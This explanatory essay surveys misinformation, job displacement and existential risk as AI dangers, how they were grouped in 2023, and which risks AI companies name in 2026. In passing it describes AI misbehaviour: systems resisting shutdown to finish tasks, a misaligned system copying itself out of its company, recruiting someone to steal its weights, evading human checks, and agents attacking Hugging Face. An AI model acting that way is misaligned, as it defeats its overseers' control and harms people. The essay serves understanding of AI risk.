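# Misinformation, job displacement and existential risk as the dangers AI companies name

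## What do the three categories mean?

Misinformation, job displacement and existential risk are three dangers that people commonly associate with advanced artificial intelligence. Misinformation is false or misleading content. Job displacement is the loss of work, or of demand for workers, because AI does tasks that people used to do for pay. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. AI developers, researchers and journalists have often named the three together since a series of public statements in 2023, although the leading companies' own lists are now different.

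Most of those companies are frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. A single general-purpose model can translate a contract, write software and answer a medical question, whereas older AI systems usually did one job, such as recognising faces. The European Commission quotes the EU AI Act's definition, which says that such a model "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into many other products.

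"Frontier" is a relative word, since a model at the frontier one year is behind it the next. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a transparency law for AI developers, defines a frontier model more firmly as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, including any later rounds of training. The law requires a state department to reconsider that definition every year.

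### Misinformation

Suppose someone uses an image generator to fake a photograph of a flooded polling station and posts it on election morning, hoping that voters in the district will stay at home. A neighbour believes it and shares it as a warning. The picture is misinformation in both posts because it is false, regardless of intent. Only the first post is disinformation, which is misinformation spread with intent to deceive. If a government paid a team to post hundreds of such pictures from fake local accounts, that would be an influence operation, which is an organised, covert effort to sway public opinion.

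The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder*, a framework for research and policy, uses slightly different categories, based on whether content is false and whether the person sharing it means harm. It limits misinformation to false content shared without meaning harm, which includes the neighbour's post but not the forger's. It also includes "mal-information", genuine material shared to do damage, such as private messages made public. For AI, the broader sense of misinformation is probably more useful, because intent is hard to judge from a picture and language models produce false sentences that no person intended.

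Those unintended errors can be either mistakes or misalignment. A chatbot may answer a legal question by citing a court case that never existed, though neither the user nor the developer wanted a false answer. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper on preventing severe harm from AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call it a mistake when a system causes harm without knowing that its output would do so. They call it misalignment when the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, as when its confident answers survive human checking although it "knows" they are wrong. They admit that they use "know" loosely, to include, for instance, a bias the model picked up in training. A false sentence on a screen may therefore come from a user who asked for it, a model that made a mistake, or a misaligned model. The sentence looks the same in each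 case, but a filter on harmful requests would help only in the first.

Like misinformation, fraud relies on false content, but a fraudster wants a particular victim's money and usually doesn't care what the public believes.

Whether misinformation does political damage depends partly on whether it changes minds, which researchers try to measure as a persuasion effect. They show some people a message, or let them talk with a chatbot, and compare the change in their stated views with the change in a control group. The measure does not take accuracy into account, so the size of the effect does not show whether a message was true or fabricated.

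### Job displacement

Occupational exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. At an agency that translates appliance manuals from German into English, the staff's tasks include drafting, checking terminology, fixing the layout and phoning the manufacturer about an ambiguous instruction. Exposure describes only what is technically possible, so translators could be highly exposed in a country where no agency has bought the software.

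Once this agency buys the software, the translators may keep drafting while it suggests phrases, which is help with a task, or the software may write the drafts itself, which is automation of a task. Either use could reduce the work available for the twenty translators or leave it unchanged, depending on how many translations manufacturers order. Suppose automating the drafts halves the hours each manual takes. If the agency cuts its prices and manufacturers respond by ordering twice as many translations, there is still work for twenty translators. If orders stay the same, there is work for only ten. The same is true if the software's suggestions let translators get through twice as many manuals.

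The flat-orders case is job displacement, even if the agency dismisses no one. The agency may not replace people who retire, or may stop sending its overflow to freelancers, whose lost income doesn't appear in redundancy notices. Employment across the economy can also stay steady if other firms take on as many people as the agency sheds, though that may not help a 55-year-old translator who loses work.

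### Existential risk

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). A risk is existential if it threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently destroy most of its potential. In one AI scenario, a company builds a system more capable than its own staff, and the system pursues an aim that nobody intended. It copies itself to computers outside the company, and by the time people notice, they have lost control of it, meaning they can no longer correct or stop it. Loss of control need not be an existential catastrophe, since people might regain control or the system might do limited damage. It becomes one if the system kills everyone, or if it keeps humanity permanently powerless and ruins its prospects.

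Extinction by itself does not define the category. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually in any case, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe has to lie in dying out early. Humanity could also survive and still lose its future. Besides extinction, Bostrom lists three classes of existential catastrophe, which he defines by reference to "technological maturity", roughly the most productive economy and the fullest control over nature that anyone could achieve:

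- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because a stable world regime blocks further technological change;
- flawed realization, in which it gets there in a dismal form that nobody can put right;
- subsequent ruination, in which it gets there with good prospects and later destroys them.

Under Bostrom's definition, a disaster that humanity recovers from is not an existential risk, however many people it kills. He grades risks by scope (how many people, over how many generations) and severity, and only a crushing harm that reaches all or almost all future generations is existential. The Spanish flu and the two world wars are barely visible on his graph of world population. His earlier paper *Existential Risks* similarly distinguishes "endurable" disasters, which people can recover from or find ways to live with, from "terminal" ones.

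To explain why existential risk is set apart from even a war that kills most of humanity, Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much bigger, because the� second also prevents the lives of everyone who would have been born afterwards. Bostrom estimates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 lives of normal length would be lost. His argument assumes, as he openly states, that a life has the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person exists yet. Someone who rejects that assumption can still think the second war is worse,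 but by much less.

Laws and company policies often set a much lower bar, which they call catastrophic risk. In California's statute, the term covers a single incident in which a frontier model materially contributes, in one of several listed ways, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In arguments about AI risk, "catastrophic" can shift in meaning between fifty casualties and the end of humanity without anyone noticing.

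The other difficulty is estimating probability, because there are no past existential catastrophes to count. Bostrom concedes that rigorous statistics cannot give precise odds for speculative technologies, and adds that a reassuring analysis may itself be wrong. In a made-up example, an expert puts the chance of some disaster at one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, and if it is, the chance of disaster is one in a hundred. The possibility of error then adds a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the expert's original figure. This is a good reason to distrust very small estimates, but it doesn't show what the numbers should be.

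### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with AI. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Shah and colleagues separate the two by whether the person or the AI system has bad intent, because the defences differ. Their example of misuse is a hacker who uses an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. A developer can defend against this by training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious requests, restricting dangerous abilities to vetted users and preventing theft of the model. These measures don't address misalignment, for which the developer needs better ways of judging the model's behaviour during training and, in case training fails, controls like those used for an untrusted employee.

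Reducing misalignment can make misuse worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that AI which reliably serves human goals creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, since some humans have terrible goals. They think alignment methods could in principle avoid this side effect, but that many current ones plausibly add to the danger. Misalignment and misuse can also occur together. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

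Frontier labs set out much of their response in safety frameworks. These are published rules on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what safeguards each capability requires. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the rules require stronger safeguards.

### The three compared

| | Misinformation | Job displacement | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes the harm | People who make or spread false content; models that make errors | Employers and customers who choose AI over paid workers | A misaligned system, or people who misuse a powerful one |
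| When people expect it | Now | Now and over the coming years; the scale is in dispute | In the future; forecasts run from a few years to never |
| Can people reverse it? | Often, though a correction may come too late for an election | Partly, through new jobs or retraining, at a cost to the worker | No, by definition |
| How to measure it | Persuasion experiments; tracking of known influence operations | Data on jobs, hiring and pay, set against an estimate of what would have happened without AI | No past cases; tests of AI abilities and behaviour, plus expert judgement |
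| Who could prevent it | AI developers, online platforms, publishers, election authorities | Employers and governments, with developers in a minor role | Frontier labs and governments, if they act beforehand |

Job displacement differs from the other two because it happens when AI works as its buyers want. It requires no misuse, and even a perfectly aligned model would displace the agency's translators. It fits Shah and colleagues' category of structural risks. These harms arise among many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented them. Shah and colleagues consider such risks much harder for a developer to address because the remedy often requires new norms or institutions.

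### Three hard cases

Arshad (2026) reports in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* that a caller told Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He then played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico, but her daughter had been at work the whole time.

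The recording was false and the caller meant harm, so it counts as disinformation on the Council of Europe's two tests. But the harm was a theft, which changed nobody's opinion on a public question and would not show up in a persuasion experiment. It makes more sense to classify the case as fraud and, since a person deliberately used AI to commit it, as misuse. The amounts can be far larger. Arshad also describes a finance worker in Hong Kong who paid out about $25.6 million of the engineering firm Arup's money after a video call on which all his colleagues, including the chief financial officer, were fakes. ABC News, in *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), reports charges against three people over an alleged scheme to steal about $129 million. The people best placed to prevent such thefts may not work at frontier labs. Some voice-cloning products from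 more specialised companies, such as ElevenLabs, have asked users only to tick a box confirming that they have the right to copy a voice.

Suppose a company dismisses 500 support staff and tells investors that AI now handles their work. If software really does answer the customers' questions, this is job displacement. But the company may have hired too many people in a boom or lost customers, and AI is a more flattering explanation than either. It may also be cutting staff to pay for AI equipment, or because it hopes the software will be good enough by next year. In those two cases, AI contributed to the dismissals but hasn't taken over the tasks. Investors can't tell from the announcement alone which explanation is true. A better test is to check six months later whether software does the tasks, the remaining staff or a contractor abroad do them, or the tasks have disappeared because the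 company lost customers. Even then, someone has to estimate how many of the 500 would have lost their jobs anyway. Firms can also understate AI's role, as when one loses customers to a rival's AI and blames its layoffs on a weak market.

Suppose a person with some laboratory training follows a chatbot's advice, then makes and releases a pandemic virus that kills two million people. This is misuse because the user intended the harm, and a more obedient model would not have prevented it. Under California's law, the underlying danger is a catastrophic risk if the model gave expert-level assistance and contributed materially to the deaths, but not if the harm came from information that was publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. That exception raises the question of how much the model added to what a determined person could have found without it, which comes up in nearly every argument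 about AI and weapons.

A pandemic that killed two million people would not be an existential catastrophe. Humanity recovered from the Spanish flu, which killed many more. The same virus would cause an existential catastrophe only if it killed everyone or led to a collapse from which civilisation never recovered. Otherwise, the pandemic would fit none of the three categories, because the deaths would not result from misinformation, job displacement or a threat to humanity's whole future.

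## How did these three concerns come to be named together?

Nobody seems to have drawn up misinformation, job displacement and existential risk as a considered list of AI's dangers. Such a list would probably also include disasters too small to be existential, such as a pandemic that kills two million people. Computer scientists were already discussing job losses and loss of control in 2015, and OpenAI warned about machine-written disinformation in 2019. The three concerns came together in prominent public statements over about ten weeks in the spring of 2023, and campaigners, senators and reporters did more to join them than AI companies did.

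### Jobs and control in 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter to the AI field. According to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January. They included DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Geoffrey Hinton of Google and the University of Toronto, Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, who helped found OpenAI later that year, also signed. They all signed as individuals, with their employers' names beside their own.

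The letter they signed, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls for research into gaining the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls", but doesn't name any pitfalls. Those are in a longer research agenda attached to the letter. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and the physicist Max Tegmark drafted the agenda, with comments from Hassabis and many others.

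Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, put unemployment and inequality among the short-term topics. They wanted forecasts of which jobs machines would take over and in what order, and studies of remedies such as a basic income. They put loss of control several pages later, among the long-term topics. They reasoned that a system which picks the actions most likely to complete its task has reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't complete the task once it is off. They also quoted the plan for a Stanford study of AI, which raised the possibility of superintelligent systems that "would threaten humanity".

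They did not argue that this was likely. They reported that an earlier panel of AI researchers had been sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid and sustained self-improvement by machines. They argued for doing the research anyway, just as people insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen.

The agenda included job displacement and existential risk, but in different halves of the document, with autonomous weapons, privacy and cyberattacks between them. It had no item on misinformation, probably because computers could not yet write a convincing page of prose.

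### OpenAI and deceptive text, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. Given an opening, it could continue for a page or more. It wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it also made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it was worried about misuse. *Better language models and their implications*, its post announcing the model, listed four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing. OpenAI thought such technology was reducing the cost of "waging disinformation campaigns". The company raised these concerns unprompted, and acting on them did some damage to its reputation for openness. The post's seven authors included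 Ilya Sutskever, as well as Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic. The post contains no warning about jobs or human extinction.

The press coverage was more dramatic than the announcement. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* describes a flurry of coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release", a phrase OpenAI's post does not contain. OpenAI's staff had called the decision an experiment and wrote that they weren't sure it was right and that other researchers could already reproduce the model.

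OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, publishing larger and larger versions over nine months. MIT Technology Review reported that the February version was only 8% of the full size. Meanwhile, outside researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for any of four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of ten. The full version scored 6.91 and a version half its size scored 6.72, so withholding the largest model gave the public little extra protection.

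OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That is weak evidence of safety, since the company acknowledged that it could not see every threat and expected misuse to become more likely as the text became more coherent. OpenAI's worry about AI disinformation therefore began as a forecast about later models.

### The March 2023 letter

Those later models arrived with ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published a second open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures.

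The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) raises the three concerns in consecutive questions. It asks whether we should let machines flood the public with propaganda and falsehoods, whether we should automate every job, even the satisfying ones, and whether we should build nonhuman minds that might one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It then asks whether we should risk losing control of civilisation. The list comes to three only if the last two questions are treated as one, which is reasonable because both express the fear that humans will stop being in charge.

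The questions are rhetorical, and the writers then say that such decisions must not be left to "unelected tech leaders". They were therefore using the grouping as a charge against the labs. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes Russell, Tegmark, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. It includes three DeepMind researchers, one of them a co-founder of the institute, but none of DeepMind's three founders, who had all signed in 2015. The only head of a well-known developer on the list is Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which made image generators.

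The labs did supply some of the material. For the claim that "top AI labs" had acknowledged profound risks, the institute cited two press interviews, one with Hassabis in *Time* and one with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whom ABC News quoted in its headline as "a little bit scared". Its footnote on research included a paper on language models and the labour market that OpenAI had just published. The rest of the footnote mixes books on superintelligence with work on the social harms of language models. These came from separate groups of researchers who did not always agree on what mattered, and the letter put them under one heading.

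### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton's research on neural networks underlies the models behind ChatGPT and its rivals. On 1 May 2023, Cade Metz of the *New York Times* reported that Hinton, then 75, was leaving Google so he could speak freely about the harm AI might do. The job was only part-time, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, but no researcher as eminent had left a large AI company and issued such a warning before.

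Other outlets condensed the interview into a sequence of dangers. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* begins with the immediate worry, realistic fakes that leave people unable to tell what is true. Later, AI might eliminate jobs, and it might even "get rid of humanity itself" if it learns to read and write code without human help. Hinton no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Fortune (2023) instead led with misuse, quoting his remark that it was hard to see how to stop "bad actors" from using AI for bad things.

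This is the most familiar form of the grouping, with fakes as the present danger, job losses next and the threat to humanity last. The worries were Hinton's, but reporters chose which of them to put in a short article and in what order. Readers can also rarely tell from a published interview which subjects the interviewer brought up.

Hinton was not speaking for Google either, since he had resigned to avoid doing so. The same day, he objected to the suggestion that he had left to criticise the company, which he said had "acted very responsibly", according to Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google*. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied for the company. His statement, as quoted in the same article, mentioned a responsible approach and "emerging risks" but named none of the three concerns.

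### Altman before the Senate

Two weeks later, on 16 May, Altman, the head of a frontier lab, discussed these concerns under oath before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Christina Montgomery of IBM also testified, as did Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry who had signed the March letter. Hendrix's *Transcript: Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023) shows who raised which concerns.

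In his opening remarks, Altman spoke of "serious risks" in general and asked for rules on the most powerful models, without naming any of the three dangers. His only comment about jobs was a prediction that there would be fantastic ones.

The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, introduced the subject of job losses. He called the displacement of millions of workers perhaps his biggest nightmare, then read out a line Altman had written in 2015, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman may have been thinking of the effect on jobs. This is a strange reading of a sentence about human survival, and it shows how easily the categories were conflated at the hearing.

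Altman answered the question about jobs but did not address the quotation. He said that GPT-4 was good at "tasks, not jobs", and that it would automate some jobs entirely but better ones would replace them. He added that government would be mostly responsible for reducing the harm to workers. Marcus then said that Altman's worst fear was surely not unemployment and that Altman had never said what it was. Altman replied, without mentioning extinction, that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he said could happen in many ways.

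The senators also raised elections before Altman did. Josh Hawley asked about research suggesting that language models could predict public opinion, which campaigns or foreign governments might exploit. Altman called this one of his "areas of greatest concern" and extended it to models' general ability to manipulate and persuade, including through one-to-one conversation. Amy Klobuchar said her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long queues at a polling place in a Lutheran church in Bloomington, Minnesota, and the tweet it wrote directed voters to an invented address. Altman replied that OpenAI could detect someone generating such tweets in bulk, even if a single one was harmless.

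John Kennedy was the only senator to ask about AI killing everyone. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology "to kill all of us", and to name the rules they would impose. Altman proposed a licensing agency, independent audits and safety tests, such as checking whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. When Jon Ossoff asked which abilities should trigger a licence, Altman suggested, off the cuff, the ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create new biological agents.

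These answers are the best guide to what Altman contributed himself, because the senators had left the content open. A developer can test a model for self-replication, persuasion and help with biological weapons. This list leaves out job displacement, and it looks more like the safety frameworks that companies later wrote than like the list of misinformation, jobs and extinction.

Near the end, Altman said most of the hearing had been about current risks. He thought that was appropriate, but also wanted time for the challenges of more capable systems. Hawley then read out the list of harms he had been keeping: lost jobs, invaded privacy, manipulated behaviour, manipulated opinions and damaged elections. He asked whether he had missed anything, but moved on to the proposed six-month pause before anyone could answer. Nobody later added extinction to the list.

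Witnesses mostly answer what senators ask, so we can infer little about Altman's beliefs from what he didn't mention. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted to put on record. It covered six areas of possible harm under separate headings: privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic impacts.

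Misinformation, broadly defined, therefore took up two of the six, one for the model's own errors and one for deliberate campaigns. Altman stressed that the false content in such campaigns does significant harm only if someone distributes it, which spread the responsibility beyond OpenAI. He expected AI to displace jobs, create new ones and raise productivity, and said OpenAI was funding research into measures such as better unemployment insurance. The testimony contains no reference to extinction. Altman came closest when he promised to test for abilities that could be "significantly destabilizing for public safety and national security" and noted that outside evaluators had checked GPT-4 for the ability to act autonomously.

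### A sentence about extinction

Two weeks after the hearing, Altman signed a much starker warning. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis and Dario Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, also signed, so the heads of three frontier labs had endorsed the same words. Hinton and Bengio were among the other signatories.

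The statement does not mention misinformation or jobs. Its organisers explained in a preface that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they had kept the text brief to overcome this difficulty. A single sentence could also attract people who would never have agreed on a longer list or on a pause. Critics soon objected that the statement distracted from harms already occurring.

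The labs' leaders gave their strongest collective backing to existential risk on its own, in a statement that a nonprofit had circulated. Disinformation is the concern that most clearly began inside a lab, since OpenAI acted on that fear in 2019 without being asked. The companies did the least to present job displacement as a danger. OpenAI studied it and admitted it would happen, but Altman presented it as a transition that would end well, while Blumenthal, Hawley and the March letter described it as a threat.

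It was mainly people outside the AI companies who grouped the three dangers together. The Future of Life Institute listed them to challenge the labs, reporters arranged Hinton's fears into a timeline, and senators asked the same executive about unemployment, elections and human extinction in a single morning. No lab document from these years gives those three as its list of dangers. Altman or another executive may well have named all three in one of that spring's many interviews, but the interviewer would probably have chosen the questions. AI companies have named each of these dangers, but the claim that they chose the set is much harder to support.

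## Which dangers do the leading AI companies name today?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a short list of AI's main dangers. Both lists consist of economic disruption, misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and loss of control. Two of the three concerns from 2023 therefore remain in some form, but other kinds of misuse have replaced misinformation. The other companies' statements are harder to compare, though none of those below has misinformation as a main heading.

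### Amodei's five dangers, then three

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a long account of the dangers in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appears in about 2027. It has 50 million inhabitants, all of them more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and they take ten actions for each one a human takes. Amodei then asks what a national security adviser should worry about, and gives five answers:

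- autonomy risks, in which the AI country has hostile aims of its own and might dominate the world;
- misuse for destruction, in which terrorists use obedient AI to do far more damage than they could alone;
- misuse for seizing power, in which a dictator or a company uses it to rule everyone else;
- economic disruption, in which AI is peaceful but causes mass unemployment or concentrates wealth;
- indirect effects, in which very fast change destabilises society in ways that are hard to foresee.

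Job displacement comes under economic disruption. Existential risk has no heading of its own because several of the listed dangers could lead to it. Hostile AI systems might exterminate humanity, and a dictator with enough AI might impose a totalitarian state that people can't escape. If such a state covered the world and never fell, it would probably meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, even if everyone were still alive.

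Misinformation has no heading either. The nearest thing is propaganda, one of four tools that Amodei expects a would-be dictator to use, along with autonomous weapons, surveillance and AI advice on strategy. He has in mind an AI agent that gets to know someone over years and shapes all their opinions, which it might do without saying anything false. He thinks AI companies could do this to their own customers, and he ranks the companies fourth among the actors he worries about, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres.

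Some readers found Amodei's labels too gentle. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei writes "autonomy" where he means AI takeover or everyone dying, which makes it easy for reluctant readers not to listen. The complaint applies more to the heading than to the text beneath it, where Amodei writes of "existential danger" and of AI systems that decide to exterminate humanity. He does deny that theory alone can show such an outcome to be inevitable, or even probable.

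In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, a Fortune article, Kahn (2026) notes that Amodei had been giving most of these warnings for years, sometimes in milder language. Kahn also thinks the essay works as marketing. Businesses buy Anthropic's models partly because they are reliable and controllable, and Amodei repeatedly cites Claude's "constitution", the company's written principles for the model, as a protection against several of the dangers. Kahn doesn't take this as a sign of insincerity, and the dangers can still be real. But a company gains more from naming a danger that its product is supposed to handle than one it has no answer to, and even a warning about job losses implies to employers that the product can do the work.

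By September the list was shorter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues for slowing the improvement of AI models, partly because OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer. He writes in the introduction that the risks "include" losing control of AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He doesn't mention misinformation, the seizure of power or the indirect effects of rapid change in that sentence. The sentence is a fair guide to which dangers he puts first, though it doesn't show that he has stopped worrying about the others.

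### OpenAI's lists

OpenAI had named the same three dangers in April, in the opposite order, in a paper of policy proposals. *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* lists economic disruption, then misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, then the loss of alignment or control. Crews (2026) quotes the passage at the start of *Welcome to the Machine*, a pamphlet from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute that attacks AI industrial policy.

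Cyber Daily, a security news site, quotes a longer list from OpenAI: disruption of jobs and whole industries, misuse by bad actors, misaligned systems that evade human control, undemocratic uses of AI by governments or institutions, and concentration of power and wealth. All five have counterparts in Amodei's January essay. The overlap is less surprising given that Amodei and other founders of Anthropic used to work at OpenAI.

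OpenAI said it gave that list to raise awareness of the need for policy solutions, so the list leans towards problems that governments could address. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that critics called the April proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism". OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that accompanies the paper, describes the ideas as early and exploratory.

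Sam Altman names different dangers on different occasions. At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 he spoke of "three scary categories". Gomez, in *AI’s Three Dark Paths*, records two of them as a bad actor getting superintelligence before anyone can defend against it, and loss of control. In the last, people come to rely on AI so heavily that it ends up running society without ever rebelling. Neither misinformation nor job displacement is among the three. In an interview with the news site Axios in April 2026, which the blog post *OpenAI’s warning* (2026) summarises, he stressed cyberattacks and biological threats as the near-term dangers.

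Sam Altman's tone on jobs has changed. In 2023 he told senators that GPT-4 was good at tasks rather than jobs. In February 2026 he said at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that AI would soon be a better chief executive than he is (Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*). He still insists that he is "not a long-term jobs doomer" because he expects people to invent new roles, but he is less reassuring about the immediate future (Fortune, 2026). In a 2026 note on OpenAI's goals, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote, "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want", which TechRadar used as the title of an article.

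OpenAI now gives concentration of power far more attention than Altman did in his Senate testimony. In a statement of the company's aims quoted by TechRadar, Altman writes that either a "small handful of companies" will hold power in future or people will hold it in a decentralised way. He proposes putting general AI into as many hands as possible, which is also how OpenAI makes money. OpenAI's small Strategic Futures team works on the problem. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the first post on the team's blog, Ball asks how to restructure a free society so that individual rights survive transformative AI, though he speaks only for himself.

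In the starkest warning from inside OpenAI, Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The dangers he names are AI's growing skill at breaking into computer systems, agents with objectives of their own, engineered pathogens and extreme concentration of power. He discusses work only when he asks how to preserve the value of being human once AI can do most tasks.

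### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The Google DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues sorts dangers by cause, into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, so it has no separate heading for misinformation, job displacement or existential risk. Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, usually gives a shorter answer. He told CNN in June 2025 that he worried less about mass job losses than about bad actors getting hold of the technology and a lack of guardrails on autonomous systems. He named the same two worries to the BBC in New Delhi in February 2026.

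In his open letter *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentions "novel safety concerns" without naming any. His most specific fear is about work. He accuses unnamed rivals of wanting to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on handouts. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute had made a similar charge about job displacement against the labs.

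Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic about existential risk, was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. In 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that talk of AI as a threat to humanity was "complete B.S." One of his reasons was that language models could not really reason or plan and were less clever than a house cat. That reason is much less convincing now, because by September 2026 Pachocki was describing models that operate computers, collaborate with one another and carry out research projects. LeCun's other argument, that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, does not depend on how capable the models are.

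Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also plays down the danger. In Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, including the forecast of mass job losses. Nvidia would lose sales if its customers slowed down, and Anthropic gains some from a reputation for caution. These commercial interests are a reason to check both men's arguments, but they don't settle who is right.

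Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who went on to run Microsoft's AI division, has been the company's main voice on AI's dangers. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he asks how anyone could keep a system much smarter than people contained and aligned. In an earlier essay that year, he warned that people would start to believe chatbots were conscious. He also told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, though he presented this more as a forecast than a warning.

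Elon Musk, who founded xAI, now part of SpaceX, is blunter about extinction than any of them. On Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025, he put the chance of annihilation at 20%. He is also the most cheerful about lost jobs. In November 2025 he said that work would become optional within 10 to 20 years.

The table combines these statements with the main dangers in the safety frameworks that Meta, Microsoft and xAI published in 2025.

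| Company | Misinformation | Job displacement | Existential risk | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only as propaganda, in January 2026 | Yes | Yes, through hostile AI or loss of control | Cyberattacks, bioterrorism, seizure of power, concentrated wealth, unhealthy reliance on AI |
| OpenAI | Not listed | Yes | Loss of control | Cyberattacks, biological threats, undemocratic use, concentrated power and wealth |
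| Google DeepMind | Not a heading; false answers can count as mistakes | A lesser worry for Hassabis | Misalignment and loss of control | Misuse by bad actors, structural risks |
| Meta | Not listed | Yes, as a rival's aim | Unspecified "safety concerns"; LeCun rejected the idea | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons |
| Microsoft | Not listed | Forecast, but not as a danger | Loss of control | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, belief in conscious chatbots |
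| xAI | Not listed | Forecast as a benefit | Yes; Musk gives a probability | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons |

"Loss of control" in the table means something less severe than existential risk, and companies seem to prefer the milder phrase in policy papers. It also describes something engineers can test for.

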